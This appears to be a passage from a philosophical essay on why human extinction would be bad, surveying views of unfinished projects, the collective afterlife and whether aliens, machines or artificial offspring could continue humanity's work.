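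Knutzen concludes that if we knew only that one future had great cultural achievement and another had much less, it would seem appropriate to hope for the first. He allows that welfare might almost always outweigh cultural achievement, but says it would not follow that achievement had no weight. This is close to Levy's cautious claim that the loss of collective projects "has some weight", but it does not support the bolder claim about "a great deal of the harm".

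### Whose business it is

An anonymous reviewer asked Knutzen whose business would be unfinished. For much of its history, science was limited to privileged classes in a few cultures, who sometimes pursued it at the expense of other people's projects. A peasant who died in 1700 without having heard of Newton might have had no part in the project of physics.

Knutzen replies that "humanity's business" is shorthand for any human projects of the right kind, and that science is just a convenient example. A project need not belong to everyone for its interruption to be bad. Most people in a medieval town did not help build its cathedral, but it would still have been a pity if the builders had left it unfinished. Knutzen also says that science has very wide appeal and is open to all, at least in aspiration.

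In the relay race, the peasant who grew Newton's food is on the team, because Knutzen counts this sort of support as part of what makes science possible. But he also says that a share in the achievement comes from *appropriate* participation, and it is doubtful that forced participation qualifies. If a government seized a man's land to build an observatory, he supported astronomy in a sense, but it would be insulting to tell his grandchildren that he shared in its achievements. Knutzen accepts that worthwhile projects can conflict, and treats how to handle those conflicts as a separate question of justice. We can agree that an unfinished science would be a loss without deciding who should have borne the burden of pursuing it. The two questions are harder to separate when we decide which unfinished projects to list, because the projects of conquered peoples often ended long ago and so are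 left off a list of what extinction would interrupt.

Knutzen ends his paper by saying it would be worth finding out how many people care about where humanity as a whole is heading. Coleman and colleagues' American participants gave weight to the loss of human progress, which suggests that philosophers and scientists are not the only people who care, though it is unclear exactly what the participants meant by "progress".

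A more radical objection is that humanity has no projects to leave unfinished. *The Extinction of the Human Species Won't Matter*, an essay on the Philosopher's Beard blog, argues that a species is only a taxonomic unit, a way of grouping creatures with similar and compatible bodies. On this view, a species lacks the psychological unity of a person's life and has no "life projects". It exists even less than a tree or a rock does, so it cannot have an interest in its own survival.

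All of this could be true without harming Knutzen's view. He points out that a runner can want her team to win without believing that the team has interests beyond those of its members. She wants certain people to do certain things in a certain order. In the same way, he wants future people to take science further, and he does not think that the species *Homo sapiens* will be pleased if they do. He contrasts this with Hegel's view that the purpose of history is for Spirit to become conscious of itself, a purpose that ordinary people may find quite alien.

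The essay also grants that people care about their children's future and about institutions, such as countries, that last for many generations, and that these would end if there were no more humans. The project account requires little more than this, since universities and scientific disciplines are also such institutions. The essay's real target is the species view. Its author sees nothing to regret if humans slowly evolve into something else or move into computers, and Levy, who would happily see humanity merge with aliens, has no reason to disagree.

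Knutzen also disagrees with Levy about whether a thing can be good without being good for someone. Levy accepted that it can't, so he had to say for whom the end of science would be bad. Knutzen treats the value as impersonal. He thinks it is good for the work to go further, regardless of who does it or whether all of them find it meaningful. He therefore doesn't need to identify a victim, but he has to defend the idea that there can be a loss without one, as proponents of the welfare view do.

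### Work finished, or never begun

Knutzen's view implies that extinction would sometimes involve no loss of the kind he describes, which he himself expects people to find very implausible. If humans had never taken on any goal-directed projects, or had completed all the worthwhile ones, they would have no worthwhile project left to finish. Yet it seems terrible for a happy and peaceful people to die out, whether or not they have taken up projects such as physics.

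Knutzen answers that unfinished business is only one reason extinction is bad. A doctor who says that smoking is bad because it causes lung cancer is not mistaken just because smoking also damages the heart. Where nothing is unfinished, other explanations can account for why extinction is bad, including the welfare view, which Knutzen thinks is probably part of the truth.

This is a good answer to the objection that the account explains nothing, but it also provides a way to measure how much the account explains. The painless asteroid could instead arrive after humanity has completed science and every other project with a goal. If that seems almost as bad as the asteroid arriving today, progress-value can account for only a small part of what is bad about extinction now. Many people would probably find the two about equally bad. This would trouble Levy less than Knutzen, because people who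 had finished science would still be singing and telling stories, and the asteroid would end that.

Masny thinks Knutzen need not have accepted the awkward result. Wolf describes meaning in a single life as coming from active engagement in worthwhile projects. If meaning in history is similar, it comes from projects that need not have an end. Finishing the Sagrada Família, the Barcelona church begun more than 140 years ago, will not complete architecture. Most countries have outlawed slavery, but keeping it outlawed takes continual effort. Art and justice can therefore keep giving us reasons to continue after science is finished.

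Masny argues similarly about a humanity that never started any projects. Wolf describes the Blob, a person who drifts through life in "hazy passivity". The Blob has no unfinished projects, but he still ought to find something worth doing. If a whole species lived like this, it too would have a reason to start something, and extinction would be bad because it would take away the chance.

This version covers the cases that were a problem for Knutzen's view, but it is a different view from his. As Masny says, extinction is then bad because it prevents future meaning, just as the welfare view says it is bad because it prevents future welfare. What matters is worthwhile activity in the future, and continuing what humans have started is only one way to provide it. Successors who ignored our science and pursued an equally worthwhile project of their own might then do just as well, unless the meaning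 has to belong to a specifically human history.

Masny argues that if meaning in history works like meaning in a life, our reasons for continuing are much broader than finishing what we have begun, and that if it works differently, Knutzen needs a new argument to show how. But the comparison with a single life may help Knutzen more than this suggests. Williams's composer could have had an equally meaningful life as a gardener, yet halfway through her symphony it would not console her to hear that she could still take up gardening. Like the Blob, she has a reason to find something worthwhile to do, but she also has a reason to finish the symphony. If humanity is like her, Masny has described the reason to find something worthwhile and Knutzen the reason to finish, and only the reason to finish favours successors who take up our work over those who start afresh.

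## Whether our efforts are in vain if no one follows us

When Williams's composer dies halfway through her symphony, she loses the half she never wrote. Levy's phrase "in vain" suggests something worse, because he worries that efforts which make no lasting difference are in danger of being meaningless, and this could apply to finished work too. If he is right, an asteroid 300 years from now would make much of what people are doing today pointless. The aliens who took up our conversation would then keep what we had already said from being meaningless, as well as adding to it.

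### A world without children

Scheffler (2012), in *The Afterlife*, asks his audience to suppose that they will live a normal life span, but that an asteroid will destroy the Earth thirty days after they die. He thinks most people would be deeply dismayed by this *doomsday scenario*, and many would see less reason to go on with what they were doing. He thinks few would dismiss it because they would not be there to see it, or weigh the end of all joy against the end of all torture to decide whether the news was good.

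His main example is research to find a cure for cancer. The cure may be decades away, so the asteroid will probably come first. Even if a researcher found it tomorrow, it would lose most of its value, which lies in the people it would save over many years. Work on earthquake safety or political reform faces at least one of these problems. The researcher's own death does not have the same effect, since people work cheerfully towards cures they never expect to see. They rely on somebody being there afterwards.

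Part of the dismay is about the violent deaths of people we love. To set that part aside, Scheffler turns to P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*, in which nobody has had a baby for more than 25 years. Everyone can still live out a full life, as in the childless ending, although here nobody chose it. James imagines worldwide apathy. People lose interest even in sex, so the British government opens "national porn shops" in case the infertility turns out to be temporary. The main character, an Oxford don, still tries to enjoy books, wine and music, but he rarely feels pleasure and can hardly tell it from pain.

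Scheffler assumes only that in such a world people would lose confidence in the value of many activities, see less reason to pursue them and care about them less. He calls this the *afterlife conjecture*, using *collective afterlife* to mean that other people go on living after one's own death. Even in such a world, people would still want relief from severe pain, and friendship would probably still matter. Games might too, since putting a hotel on a Monopoly square never had any point outside the game.

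The evidence for the conjecture is a novel, a film and Scheffler's own expectations. He considers whether the gloom might come only from disappointment, because James's characters grew up expecting humanity to go on, but replies that people who had always known they were the last generation would probably lack confidence from the start. He also considers whether the young might just be afraid that nobody will look after them in old age, but finds it incredible that a supply of caregiving robots would let people face the end of humanity calmly.

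Both replies are guesses, and it is hard to see how anyone could check them, because whenever a real community has died out, the rest of humanity has survived. The last nuns in a convent with no novices, for example, may go on tending the garden with great care, but they know that other people will pray and garden elsewhere.

Scheffler also uses his conjecture to argue that, in one respect, the survival of strangers matters more to us than our own survival. People go on valuing things although they know that they and everyone they love will die, but by his conjecture they would not if they knew that humanity was about to end. The philosopher Mark Johnston, reviewing the published lectures in Boston Review, objects that a condition of our valuing anything need not matter more to us than the things we value. The Big Bang was a condition of everything we care about, but it does not matter more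 to us than our children do. Scheffler can answer that humanity's survival, unlike the Big Bang or the oxygen in the air, is also something we care about for its own sake, but that does not show that we care about it more.

Johnston suggests a fairer test. In it, everyone you care about is in a prison that a bomb will destroy in an hour. You can free them, but if you do, a device will wipe out humanity once they have all died natural deaths. He adds that even this test is imperfect, because a little goodwill towards a very large number of strangers might determine your choice.

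### What would explain the dismay

Scheffler's explanation starts from the idea that valuing something involves more than believing it is good. A woman who values her town's choir can also feel pride and grief on its behalf, and she treats its needs as reasons to act. She will normally want it to last. Scheffler sees "something approaching a conceptual connection" between valuing a thing and wanting to preserve it.

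We can't look after what we value once we die, so we depend on other people to do so, and especially on traditions, which are meant to keep something going for longer than one generation. Traditions and friends who outlive us also make the future seem less foreign and, in Scheffler's words, "more like a party one had to leave early" than a gathering of strangers.

This would suit Levy well. If valuing science includes wanting it to continue, extinction would defeat something that people who value science already want.

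Cholbi (2015), in *Time, Value, and Collective Immortality*, doubts that the dismay reveals as much as Scheffler thinks. Scheffler takes it as evidence that we care about more than experiences, that we do not simply add up good and bad results, that we want to preserve what we value, and that we want a personal connection with the future. Cholbi argues that someone with none of these attitudes would have just as much reason to hope that humanity continues. Someone who cared only about experiences could be horrified by what the last generation would go through, and someone who simply added up results could expect a longer human future to contain more good than bad.

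She also doesn't need to see her life as a story that later people might complete. Cholbi borrows the philosopher Galen Strawson's idea of an "Episodic" person, who has little sense that the self she is now existed in the distant past or will exist in the distant future. Such a person has no life story for others to finish, but she can still think that the world would be better with people in it.

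Cholbi also questions whether valuing something involves wanting to preserve it. We can value childhood without wanting to remain children. And people who want to keep a practice going may only want more of the good it produces. Suppose one singer wants the town's choir to survive, while another just wants good singing in the town and would be as happy if an equally good choir replaced it. Both would be upset if all singing stopped. Only the first singer's attitude would lead someone to prefer the Keepers, who continue our science, to the Rediscoverers, who build up an equally good one of their own. Everything stops in the infertile world, so we cannot tell from people's dismay at that prospect which attitude they have.

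However, Cholbi's alternative does not explain Scheffler's prediction that people in the infertile world would doubt the value of what they themselves were doing. Pity for the last generation is a reason to be sad about extinction, but it does not explain why a novelist should lose interest in the novel she is writing. She could be heartbroken about a famine abroad and still think her own work worth doing.

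Attachment to humanity might explain the despair in James's novel, even in people who have contributed nothing that could outlast them. A retired postman with no children and no unfinished work may be as badly shaken as the cancer researcher. Similarly, a man can lose interest in everything when his wife dies, even in chess, which never depended on her. Scheffler leaves room for this explanation because he thinks humanity's survival matters to us in its own right, as well as being a condition of other things mattering. But if attachment is the main cause, the despair is a form of grief, which can make an activity unbearable without making it less worthwhile.

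### Whether the despair would be justified

Scheffler distinguishes three claims about how much depends on the collective afterlife.

- The *attitudinal* claim is that many things would matter less to us if we stopped believing that others would live on after us.
- The *evaluative* claim is that things are valuable only if others will in fact live on.
- The *justificatory* claim is that we have good reason to care about things only if others will in fact live on.

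His conjecture directly supports only the attitudinal claim. To show that we also tacitly accept the other two, he imagines an all-powerful being who offers to cure the despair, either by giving humanity a future again or by giving everyone a drug that makes them falsely believe in one. Most people would not think these cures equally good, just as they would hesitate to use a pill to cure the astronomer's grief for her unfinished measurements. They would feel that the drug left them caring about things for no good reason.

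Scheffler leaves open whether these claims are true, since people can tacitly accept something false. He thinks the loss of confidence would be correct about cancer research. He is less sure about a historian who gives up his planned work on Bulgarian military history. The historian might be mistaken, or he might have discovered that the value of his work always depended on its place in a continuing human history.

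Trisel (2004), in *Human Extinction and the Value of Our Efforts*, had already argued that such despair is a mistake. He was answering Ernest Partridge, who had written that without the idea of posterity our lives would be "empty, bleak, pointless". Trisel replies that whether an effort is pointless depends on its goal. If a writer's goal is to move readers a thousand years from now, extinction would defeat it. But people graduate, marry, travel and write books without any help from future generations. And much of what makes life good, such as being with friends, may have little to do with goals.

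Trisel thinks people reach the gloomier view by raising their standards without noticing. Tolstoy at first judged his life by whether he was making progress. Later he asked why anyone should do anything if his deeds would be forgotten, which amounted to a new standard that nobody could meet. To show how unreasonable such standards are, Trisel imagines a girl who has fallen down a well and is screaming in pain. Her father learns that humanity will die out in two weeks and says there is no point in helping her. The other people at the well would look at him with disgust and pull her out.

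Scheffler already makes an exception for severe pain, so the girl in the well is not a counterexample to his view. A less urgent activity would be a better test. Suppose that, once she is out, a neighbour offers to teach her the violin. If she enjoys the lessons, they seem well worth giving even in her last two weeks. But a sensible teacher would drop the dull exercises meant to make her a fine player in ten years. So an activity's value can depend only partly on there being a future.

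Trisel also argues that achievements are events, not things. A painting will decay, but it will always be true that somebody painted it. This does not show that the achievement was worth anything, which is what Tolstoy doubted about *War and Peace*. The argument is more persuasive when an effort has already achieved its purpose. If a surgeon saved a child's life in 1950 and the child lived for decades more, an asteroid in 2300 would not take those years away. The argument does not help a team that has worked on a vaccine for twenty years without finishing it. Trisel himself says that researchers who expected their work to perish might conclude that it had been wasted.

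Trisel is also suspicious of our motives for wanting posterity. He imagines future people who despise our art and philosophy, destroy every sign that we existed, and survive on medicines that we invented but they claim as their own. He suspects we would no longer care how long such people lasted. If so, we want future people to admire us more than we want to help them.

On the project account, it should still matter that these ungrateful people continue our medicine. A researcher who had hoped for fame would get nothing from them, but one who had wanted children to stop dying of a disease would get what she wanted. It seems unfair to assume that she would have preferred fame.

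### Value that always depends on the next generation

Johnston thinks the claim about justification has a disastrous consequence. If our efforts need a human future to give them a point, that future has to include people whose own lives are worthwhile. It would be no comfort to learn that our descendants would do nothing but take part in reality shows, or that hungry aliens would keep them as docile food. But if our descendants' lives are to be worthwhile, they need a worthwhile future too.

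Suppose a generation's lives are worthwhile only if people with worthwhile lives come after it. Humanity will end at some time, and nobody will follow the last generation, so its members will not have worthwhile lives. The generation before it then fails the condition too, and so does every earlier generation, back to the first humans. Johnston compares this to a Ponzi scheme, a fraud that pays earlier investors with later investors' money and collapses when no more investors can be found. He had met a mother at a dinner party who claimed that nobody can flourish without having children who flourish. The last humans will have no children, so on her view neither they nor anyone before them can flourish.

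Whether every generation's efforts are in vain depends on exactly what they require of later generations. Suppose humanity lasts for 10,000 generations. If a generation's efforts are worthwhile only when at least five more generations follow, only the last five generations' efforts are in vain. If the efforts of those five later generations must also be worthwhile, all 10,000 generations' efforts are in vain. Scheffler says that we need humanity to survive only for "a healthy and indefinitely long period" after us, which sounds like the first condition. But Johnston is surely right that people who hope for a future want more than survival.

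Johnston's solution is that much of what is good in life does not depend on the future. People take joy in food, conversation, music, children and games, and this joy is a proper response to something good that is already there. He thinks this refutes both the claim that we need a worthwhile human future and the weaker claim that we need a human future at all.

It refutes them as claims about all value, but later generations might still add to the value of what we do. Handfield has a simple model of this. If there are *n* generations altogether, the wellbeing of generation *i* is

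*w*ᵢ(*n*) = *p*ᵢ + *s*ᵢ(*n*)

The first term stands for *private goods*, which the generation produces and enjoys on its own. The second stands for *shared goods*, which it gets when later generations take part in its projects. To see how this avoids Johnston's collapse, suppose every generation has private goods worth 60 and gains another 10 from each of the next four generations that continues its work.

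| Generations that follow | Private goods | Shared goods | Wellbeing |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 0 | 60 |
| One | 60 | 10 | 70 |
| Two | 60 | 20 | 80 |
| Three | 60 | 30 | 90 |
| Four or more | 60 | 40 | 100 |

Only the last few generations lose something because humanity ends, and even the very last has a good life. If Scheffler's conjecture is right, people in the infertile world would feel as if they had lost their 60 as well as the 40, but on this model they would have lost only the 40.

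### A loss for the last few generations

In the table, the last four generations lose a total of 100 units whenever extinction happens. This fits Lenman's view that the timing makes little impersonal difference. The table leaves out the good lives that a longer future might add, which are what matter on the welfare view.

Lenman also denies that humanity could die young. A woman who dies at twenty misses most of a normal human life, but humanity has no normal life span. In a passage that Handfield quotes, he writes that today will seem to have been our childhood if people are still here in many thousands of years, and our old age if we disappear tomorrow. He allows that it might be different if human history had some clear goal that it would be tragic to miss, but he thinks very few people now believe in one. Knutzen's account of science offers a more modest goal, which could be left unfinished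 even if humanity has no normal life span.

Handfield agrees with Lenman that a longer history is not better just for being longer. He imagines a species with about as many members as New York has people, which soon dies out, and another with about as many as Swindon, which lasts far longer. Each life in one history has an equally good counterpart in the other, and he sees no reason to prefer the longer history. He concludes that the chief reasons against extinction are *partial*, meaning that particular people have them because of their own attachments and projects, as a mother has a special reason to rescue her son. A kind stranger would also want the last generation's projects to succeed, but would not have the same stake in them.

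This is a problem for Levy's example. His asteroid arrives in 300 years, about ten generations from now. If Handfield is right, most of the harm will fall on people living much nearer the end, and the projects of people alive today will suffer less. Someone who now feels strongly that the aliens would be far better than the asteroid may be moved partly by sympathy for those later people. If she still feels this after setting that sympathy aside, she seems to be making an impartial judgement, which partial reasons do not explain.

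We can also have partial reasons to do something terrible. Suppose the next generation would continue our work but live in misery. We would gain from their existence, but the world as a whole might be worse for it. Handfield thinks that if humanity lasts long enough, it will almost certainly have to choose whether to create such a generation. In about five billion years the Sun will swell and swallow the Earth, which will have become too hot to live on millions of years before that. Any other solar system people move to will have a similar fate.

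In the end, people will still want successors to continue what they care about, but will only be able to give them wretched lives. Handfield says extinction would then be compulsory if we must not harm innocent people to benefit ourselves and if creating such lives counts as harm. A defender of the project account can accept this. A couple may badly want someone to take over their farm, but that does not entitle them to have a child who they know will live in constant pain.

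### What we owe to people who made sacrifices

In *Human Extinction and Our Obligations to the Past* (2019), Kaczmarek and Beard argue that causing our extinction, even if everybody alive agreed to it, would wrong past people who sacrificed "life, limb and livelihood" for posterity, because it would make those sacrifices less worthwhile.

Kaczmarek and Beard (2022), in *Do We Owe the Past a Future*, give the principle behind this. They argue that if someone makes a great sacrifice beyond her duty, and reasonably judges that it will enable others to achieve a greater good, then failing to promote that good wrongs her. They call this the Unfinished Business Account. It differs from Knutzen's view, which is about how far a project gets rather than what we owe to those who worked on it. They also hold that we can wrong past people in this way without making anything worse *for* them, so they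 need not claim that the dead can be harmed.

The principle is attractive in simple cases. A woman ruins her health building a sea wall so that later generations of her village can farm the land behind it. If they let the wall crumble out of laziness, they treat her badly, although she is long dead. It is less clear whether they treat her badly if they maintain the wall all their lives but freely decide not to have children, so that the village is eventually empty.

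Finneron-Burns makes two objections in *Human Extinction and Moral Worthwhileness* (2021). First, it is ambiguous what it means to realise the benefits of a sacrifice. The wall has already kept several generations dry, and that may be all the builder hoped for. Second, the argument against extinction assumes, without support, that existence is itself an important benefit. The builder wanted to protect whoever lived in the village. It does not follow that she wanted somebody always to live there, or that the villagers would have to obey her if she did.

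Knutzen's doubts about such a debt seem reasonable, since an unrequested gift does not usually create a duty to keep producing people who can enjoy it. We also risk reasoning like a gambler who keeps betting because he has already lost so much. Some of the dead sacrificed for causes we now think foolish or wicked, and we do nothing wrong by letting those causes lapse.

Handfield mentions a less demanding idea, that an action now may be more valuable because it redeems a past sacrifice. In his model this is another shared good, benefiting both the earlier generation and the present one. The villagers would then have a reason to maintain the wall, because doing so would make the builder's life more of a success. They would not owe it to her, and could weigh that reason against their own wishes. This version suits the project account better, since that account is about what would be bad rather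 than whom we would wrong.

### When the stars go out

Even if humanity escapes every asteroid, the heat death of the universe will end whatever people or their successors are doing. Scheffler recalls the nine-year-old Alvy Singer in Woody Allen's *Annie Hall*, who stops doing his homework because the universe is expanding and will one day break apart. The scene is funny because this will not happen for billions of years. But if an effort is in vain unless it makes a permanent difference, then all efforts are in vain, including Alvy's homework.

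This is a serious problem for Levy because his aliens will die out too, and everything they learned from us will disappear with them. If human efforts are in vain unless their results last forever, they are in vain both in the interbreeding case and after the painless asteroid, so futility cannot explain why the interbreeding case is better. Levy thinks we must find meaning without an endless conversation. If the aliens can do that, people waiting for the asteroid may be able to as well.

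He therefore needs a standard that finite things can meet. Scheffler observes that people want humanity to last a good while after them but do not insist that it last forever. He is not sure they have a reason for this. He guesses that we cannot connect billions of years with the scale on which we normally judge what matters. That may explain why Alvy's problem does not trouble most of us, but it does not show that we are right to be untroubled.

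Trisel describes two strange universes that help show when an effort is in vain. In one, everything people make is destroyed as soon as they finish it. An essayist who wrote to be read would give up, but one who wrote to clarify her own thoughts could carry on. In the other, people's thoughts vanish as well, so nobody could achieve anything by writing. How long the effects of an effort have to last depends on what the effort is for, so a joke's effects need to last a few seconds and a bridge's perhaps a century.

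By this standard, most contributions to Levy's conversation are not in vain even if the conversation ends. If a philosopher changes how her students think, she has done what she was trying to do, whether the conversation stops in 300 years or in three billion. Extinction prevents people from saying more, and it may disappoint those who were writing for a distant posterity, but it does not make everything already said worthless. Levy can still prefer that aliens continue the conversation, because a longer conversation can be better than a shorter one even if both must end. But his reason is then closer to Nagel's point that death deprives us of further goods than to the claim that extinction threatens the meaning of what we have done.

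Projects with a goal might be finished before the heat death, but finishing is not always enough. Suppose that on the day before the asteroid hits, one team completes the final theory of physics and another finds a cure for cancer. The physicists have achieved their goal of understanding nature, even if only briefly. The doctors have also achieved their goal, but they can treat almost nobody before the asteroid hits, and the cure was valuable mainly for the years of health it would have given people. A project like theirs needs time after it succeeds as well as before. Humanity or its successors have billions of years for both before the heat death, while an asteroid in 300 years might not leave enough time for either.

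## What a successor needs in order to continue a project

If humans leave physics unfinished and other beings finish it, those beings may have continued our work or only done similar work of their own. A reader of Levy's post on the Uehiro Centre blog asked whether humanity's project had to be one that non-humans could resume, or whether it would be enough for it to inspire a similar one. Levy replied to other parts of the comment but not to this question.

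The project account needs a standard for when a successor continues our project, and five conditions are plausible. The successor's work might have to depend on ours and share its goal. The successor might also have to understand what we did, know that we existed, and have experiences, or at least purposes. Each condition seems essential in some cases and unnecessary in others.

### Work that depends on ours

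A woman dies with half a jigsaw done, and her son finishes it. A neighbour completes her own copy of the same jigsaw. Both pictures are whole, but only the son has continued what his mother was doing, because he fitted his pieces to hers. The Rediscoverers are like the neighbour, because they build up their science from scratch.

A successor's work has to depend on ours to continue it, although people will not always care whether anyone continues a project as long as someone reaches its goal. Suppose a village is searching the hills for a lost child, and a hiker who knows nothing about the search brings her home. Nobody minds that he wasn't part of the search, but he made it unnecessary rather than continuing it.

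Dependence alone is too easy to achieve, since almost everything we do affects what comes later. In Overcoming Bias' *Who Are Your "Descendants"?*, the economist Robin Hanson claims that AIs are literally our descendants. He takes the word from the general theory of Darwinian selection, in which a thing's descendants are similar things that it causes and that tend to cause more of the same. Similarity can be passed on through DNA or through culture, which Hanson thinks has driven most human evolution for hundreds of thousands of years. On his definition, a novel has descendants if it influences other authors to write similar novels. Even a pebble has descendants if someone kicks it and it knocks others in the same direction, though he adds that these aren't very valuable, since they share few features with the person who kicked it and soon stop rolling.

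Readers objected to Hanson's definition of "descendant" because biologists use the word for biological offspring, and stretching it to cover AIs gives nobody a reason to care about them as they care about grandchildren. That seems right about affection, but the project account depends instead on our work reaching the successors in a form they can use. Hanson's observation that AIs are inheriting "pretty much everything about our culture that they are capable of inheriting" therefore supports the account more than his definition does.

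Whether successors can continue a project also depends on what reaches them. In *Be Fruitful and Multiply*, Koberlein (2025) imagines that humanity faces certain destruction and considers two legacies we could send into space: the contents of the world's libraries, in the hope that another civilisation finds them, or a fleet of arks carrying bacteria, fungi and other simple life. The microbes' descendants would inherit no human culture, but the libraries might let complete strangers carry on our work. Even then, what the finders do would have to depend on what the books say. If they burned the books to keep warm, they would owe their survival to us without continuing any of our projects.

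### Goals and understanding

A town runs out of money with its new hospital half built. A developer buys the shell, studies the architects' drawings and finishes the building as a casino. He has understood the earlier work and built on it, but he hasn't continued the project, because its purpose was to treat the sick.

But not everyone who works on a project has to share its goal. A mason who thinks religion is nonsense can help finish a cathedral for the wages, as long as somebody is directing the work. A successor civilisation could continue physics if some of its institutions pursued it, even if most of its members found the subject dull.

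Successors also wouldn't have to share the rest of our values. Scheffler concedes, in reply to critics, that matters might be different if we thought our successors would be "irredeemably depraved". He means that their survival might then no longer support our confidence in what we value. But a civilisation that tortured children and did excellent number theory would still be continuing our number theory, even if we wished that the civilisation had never existed.

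Understanding matters because preserving a project is not enough to continue it. One reader of Levy's post expected machines to outlive us and simulate the people of the past, so that the human conversation could go on forever. The simulated people would be successors like any others if they had new thoughts. But machines that only replayed what people once said would preserve the conversation without continuing it, much as a scribe who copies a geometry book without following the proofs keeps geometry available but leaves new theorems for others to prove.

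A successor can continue some tasks with very little understanding. An astronomer who spent her life measuring a slowly changing star could leave the next measurement to anyone able to read the instrument. A project as large as science can include many such people, as long as others understand enough to decide what is worth measuring.

There may also be long gaps in which nobody understands the work. *A Structural Framework for Succession* (Shkrob, 2026) describes mathematically what happens to a characteristic, such as honesty, when people retrain or copy an AI system. Shkrob intends the framework to cover institutions and biological lineages too. At each change, the characteristic may have no descendant, one or several. If it has none at some stage, it cannot have any later.

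This creates a puzzle for Levy's archive case. Nobody does any human physics between the death of the last human and the arrival of the alien archaeologists. If a project exists only while somebody is working on it, ours ended with us and the aliens have begun another. To say that they continue ours, we have to say that the unread archive kept it in existence. That seems reasonable. If a musician found half a quartet in an attic a century after the composer's death and wrote the rest, we would naturally say that she had finished the composer's quartet.

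### Knowing that we were here

Blumenthal-Barby, in *The Importance of the Collective Afterlife for Human Values*, asks how far from "humanity" we could get and still find the collective afterlife consoling. Elsewhere she argues that those who come after us need not be human, but that they must value similar things and recognise our existence, our reasons and values, and what we contributed.

Requiring recognition makes sense for her purpose. She thinks the collective afterlife matters mainly because it helps us come to terms with death and see our lives as meaningful. A dying gardener may want people to enjoy orchards and also to know that she planted this one.

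Successors would need to know a project's history to continue some projects, but probably not all. If they mowed the grass in a war cemetery without knowing that anyone was buried there, they would not be commemorating the dead. But plant breeders today would be continuing the work of the unknown farmers who first bred maize from a wild grass, even if they believed that maize had always existed in its present form. Likewise, if aliens found a human proof on a damaged disk and mistook it for the work of their own ancestors, they could still go on to prove the next theorem, and their mistake would not make the mathematics any worse.

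Blumenthal-Barby also mentions that Scheffler doesn't think his caregiver robots would be enough. But in that example the robots only look after the last humans, with no indication that they take over anyone's research, so we can learn little from it about whether machines could be our successors.

Altshuler, in *Bootstrapping the Afterlife*, offers an explanation of why people might want recognition. He thinks we care about those who come after us largely because they let us survive in a modest way. People want to leave traces that express who they were, such as books or children. Altshuler connects this with Parfit's view that survival is a matter of degree. After a woman dies, nobody will remember her experiences from the inside, but other people may remember her or act on her advice, which links their thoughts to hers. A trace can do this only if somebody responds to it, so a diary at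 the bottom of the sea doesn't help her survive.

Even on this view, successors might not need to know much about us. Altshuler disagrees with Robert Nozick, who thought people want the traces they leave to be recognized as theirs. Altshuler thinks it matters more that the traces express the person, since people seem keener to have descendants than to have everyone know whose descendants they are. Aliens who were moved by a poem without knowing who wrote it might therefore give the poet a little of what she wanted.

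Altshuler also argues that we should care about more than a human afterlife, though he has in mind the animals we threaten, not aliens or machines. Other species could not remember us or respond to anything individual in our lives, so they could not help us survive in his sense. He still thinks their survival would be a weak replacement, "the next best thing to an afterlife". He observes that in an infertile world, protecting the African rhino from humans would become a project with a clear end in sight.

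A project to protect rhinos from humans would need no successor. Once humans were extinct, they could no longer threaten the rhinos, and the conservationists would have succeeded. The rhinos would benefit from the project without continuing it.

### Danaher's artificial offspring

Danaher, in *Why we should create artificial offspring*, thinks the best successors might be ones we build. He defines "artificial offspring" as beings that humans make, directly or through other machines, and that are like us in some ways but not others. His model is Data, the android in *Star Trek*, who builds himself a daughter. Such beings would perceive the world much as we do and care about similar things, but be much less vulnerable to illness.

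1. The collective afterlife is an important source of meaning in our lives.
2. We have reason to pursue projects that are more likely to support what gives our lives meaning.
3. So we have reason to pursue projects that are more likely to secure a collective afterlife.
4. Creating artificial offspring is more likely to secure a collective afterlife of the right kind than having biological children.
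5. So we have reason to create artificial offspring.

Danaher claims only that this is one reason, which others might outweigh. He thinks it would benefit people alive now, whose lives would mean more if they could expect heirs of this kind. He doesn't suggest that people should stop having children.

He needs to show that machines could provide a collective afterlife. He points out that people in Scheffler's infertile world despair because there will be no future strangers, so family ties can't be all that matters. He finds it more plausible that we want successors to share our outlook than our genes. But those strangers would have been human and shared both with us, so the case can't show which of the two people miss.

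Danaher also imagines that the next generation will consist entirely of androids like Data, and that a meteor or a computer virus will wipe them out thirty days after your death. He expects this to cause as much despair as Scheffler's original scenario. Perhaps it would, but some of the distress would be pity for the androids. It would be better to add the androids to the infertile world and ask whether people there would return to their research and their novels.

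The claim that artificial offspring would be *better* than biological children rests mainly on what they could do. They might be more intelligent and less easily distracted, and could work without tiring. When the Earth becomes uninhabitable, they could travel between the stars without needing oxygen or fearing radiation. Danaher adds that making them would avoid the unequal burdens of pregnancy, and that they might suffer much less than humans do.

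Artificial offspring might be a useful second route even if they were not the better one. Suppose humans have a 60 per cent chance of lasting another million years, and artificial offspring would have an independent chance of 20 per cent. The chance that at least one of them lasts is then 68 per cent. But Danaher accepts that machines smarter than humans might threaten us. If building them cut our own chance to 40 per cent, the combined chance would be 52 per cent, lower than the 60 per cent we would have without them. He sensibly replies that we should proceed with care, but his fourth step still depends on how dangerous the machines would be.

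He also answers the objection that our values come from having biological bodies. Machines could have bodies too, he says, and wanting knowledge, creating art and relieving suffering do not seem to require a biological one. If artificial offspring did lose some of our values, they might make up for it by succeeding in projects at which we have failed.

This is plausible for physics but less so for much else. Much art is about hunger, sex, ageing and grief, and beings who knew none of these might find little in it to continue. It is even less plausible for medicine, because heirs who couldn't get cancer might finish the search for a cure as an intellectual puzzle but would have nobody to treat. Danaher says, however, that they would still face accidents, violence and the loss of their power supply, so they would have some reason to understand fear.

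He also wants their abilities to be within the human range or only slightly beyond it, because beings very different from us might no longer care about our projects. This is in tension with his case for preferring them, since the changes that would make them better at carrying on our work might also make them less interested in doing so.

To those who would rather enhance human beings, Danaher replies that a human enhanced enough to escape our frailties would be equivalent to artificial offspring, and that altering a body nobody fully understands is risky. He admits that creating artificial offspring might waste resources, or lead to a society in which one kind of being looks down on the other, but he thinks these are costs to weigh rather than reasons to reject the idea outright. People now publicly debate the further question of whether we should give way to such heirs.

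### Machines that feel nothing

Danaher agrees that sentience, the capacity to feel things such as pleasure and pain, is probably valuable in successors. But he points out that we can't observe it even in other people, so we infer it from their behaviour and by analogy with ourselves. He thinks we should do the same with machines. In his view, the possibility that artificial offspring feel nothing should trouble us no more than the possibility that all future humans are "philosophical zombies", who act just as we do but have no inner life.

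However, the two inferences are not equally strong. A mother knows that she has experiences, and her baby has the same kind of brain, with the same evolutionary history. A machine designed to behave like a person will do so whether or not it feels anything. Danaher adds to the difficulty by suggesting that artificial offspring might have a warning system in place of pain. If they did, pulling their hands away from a fire would not show that it hurt.

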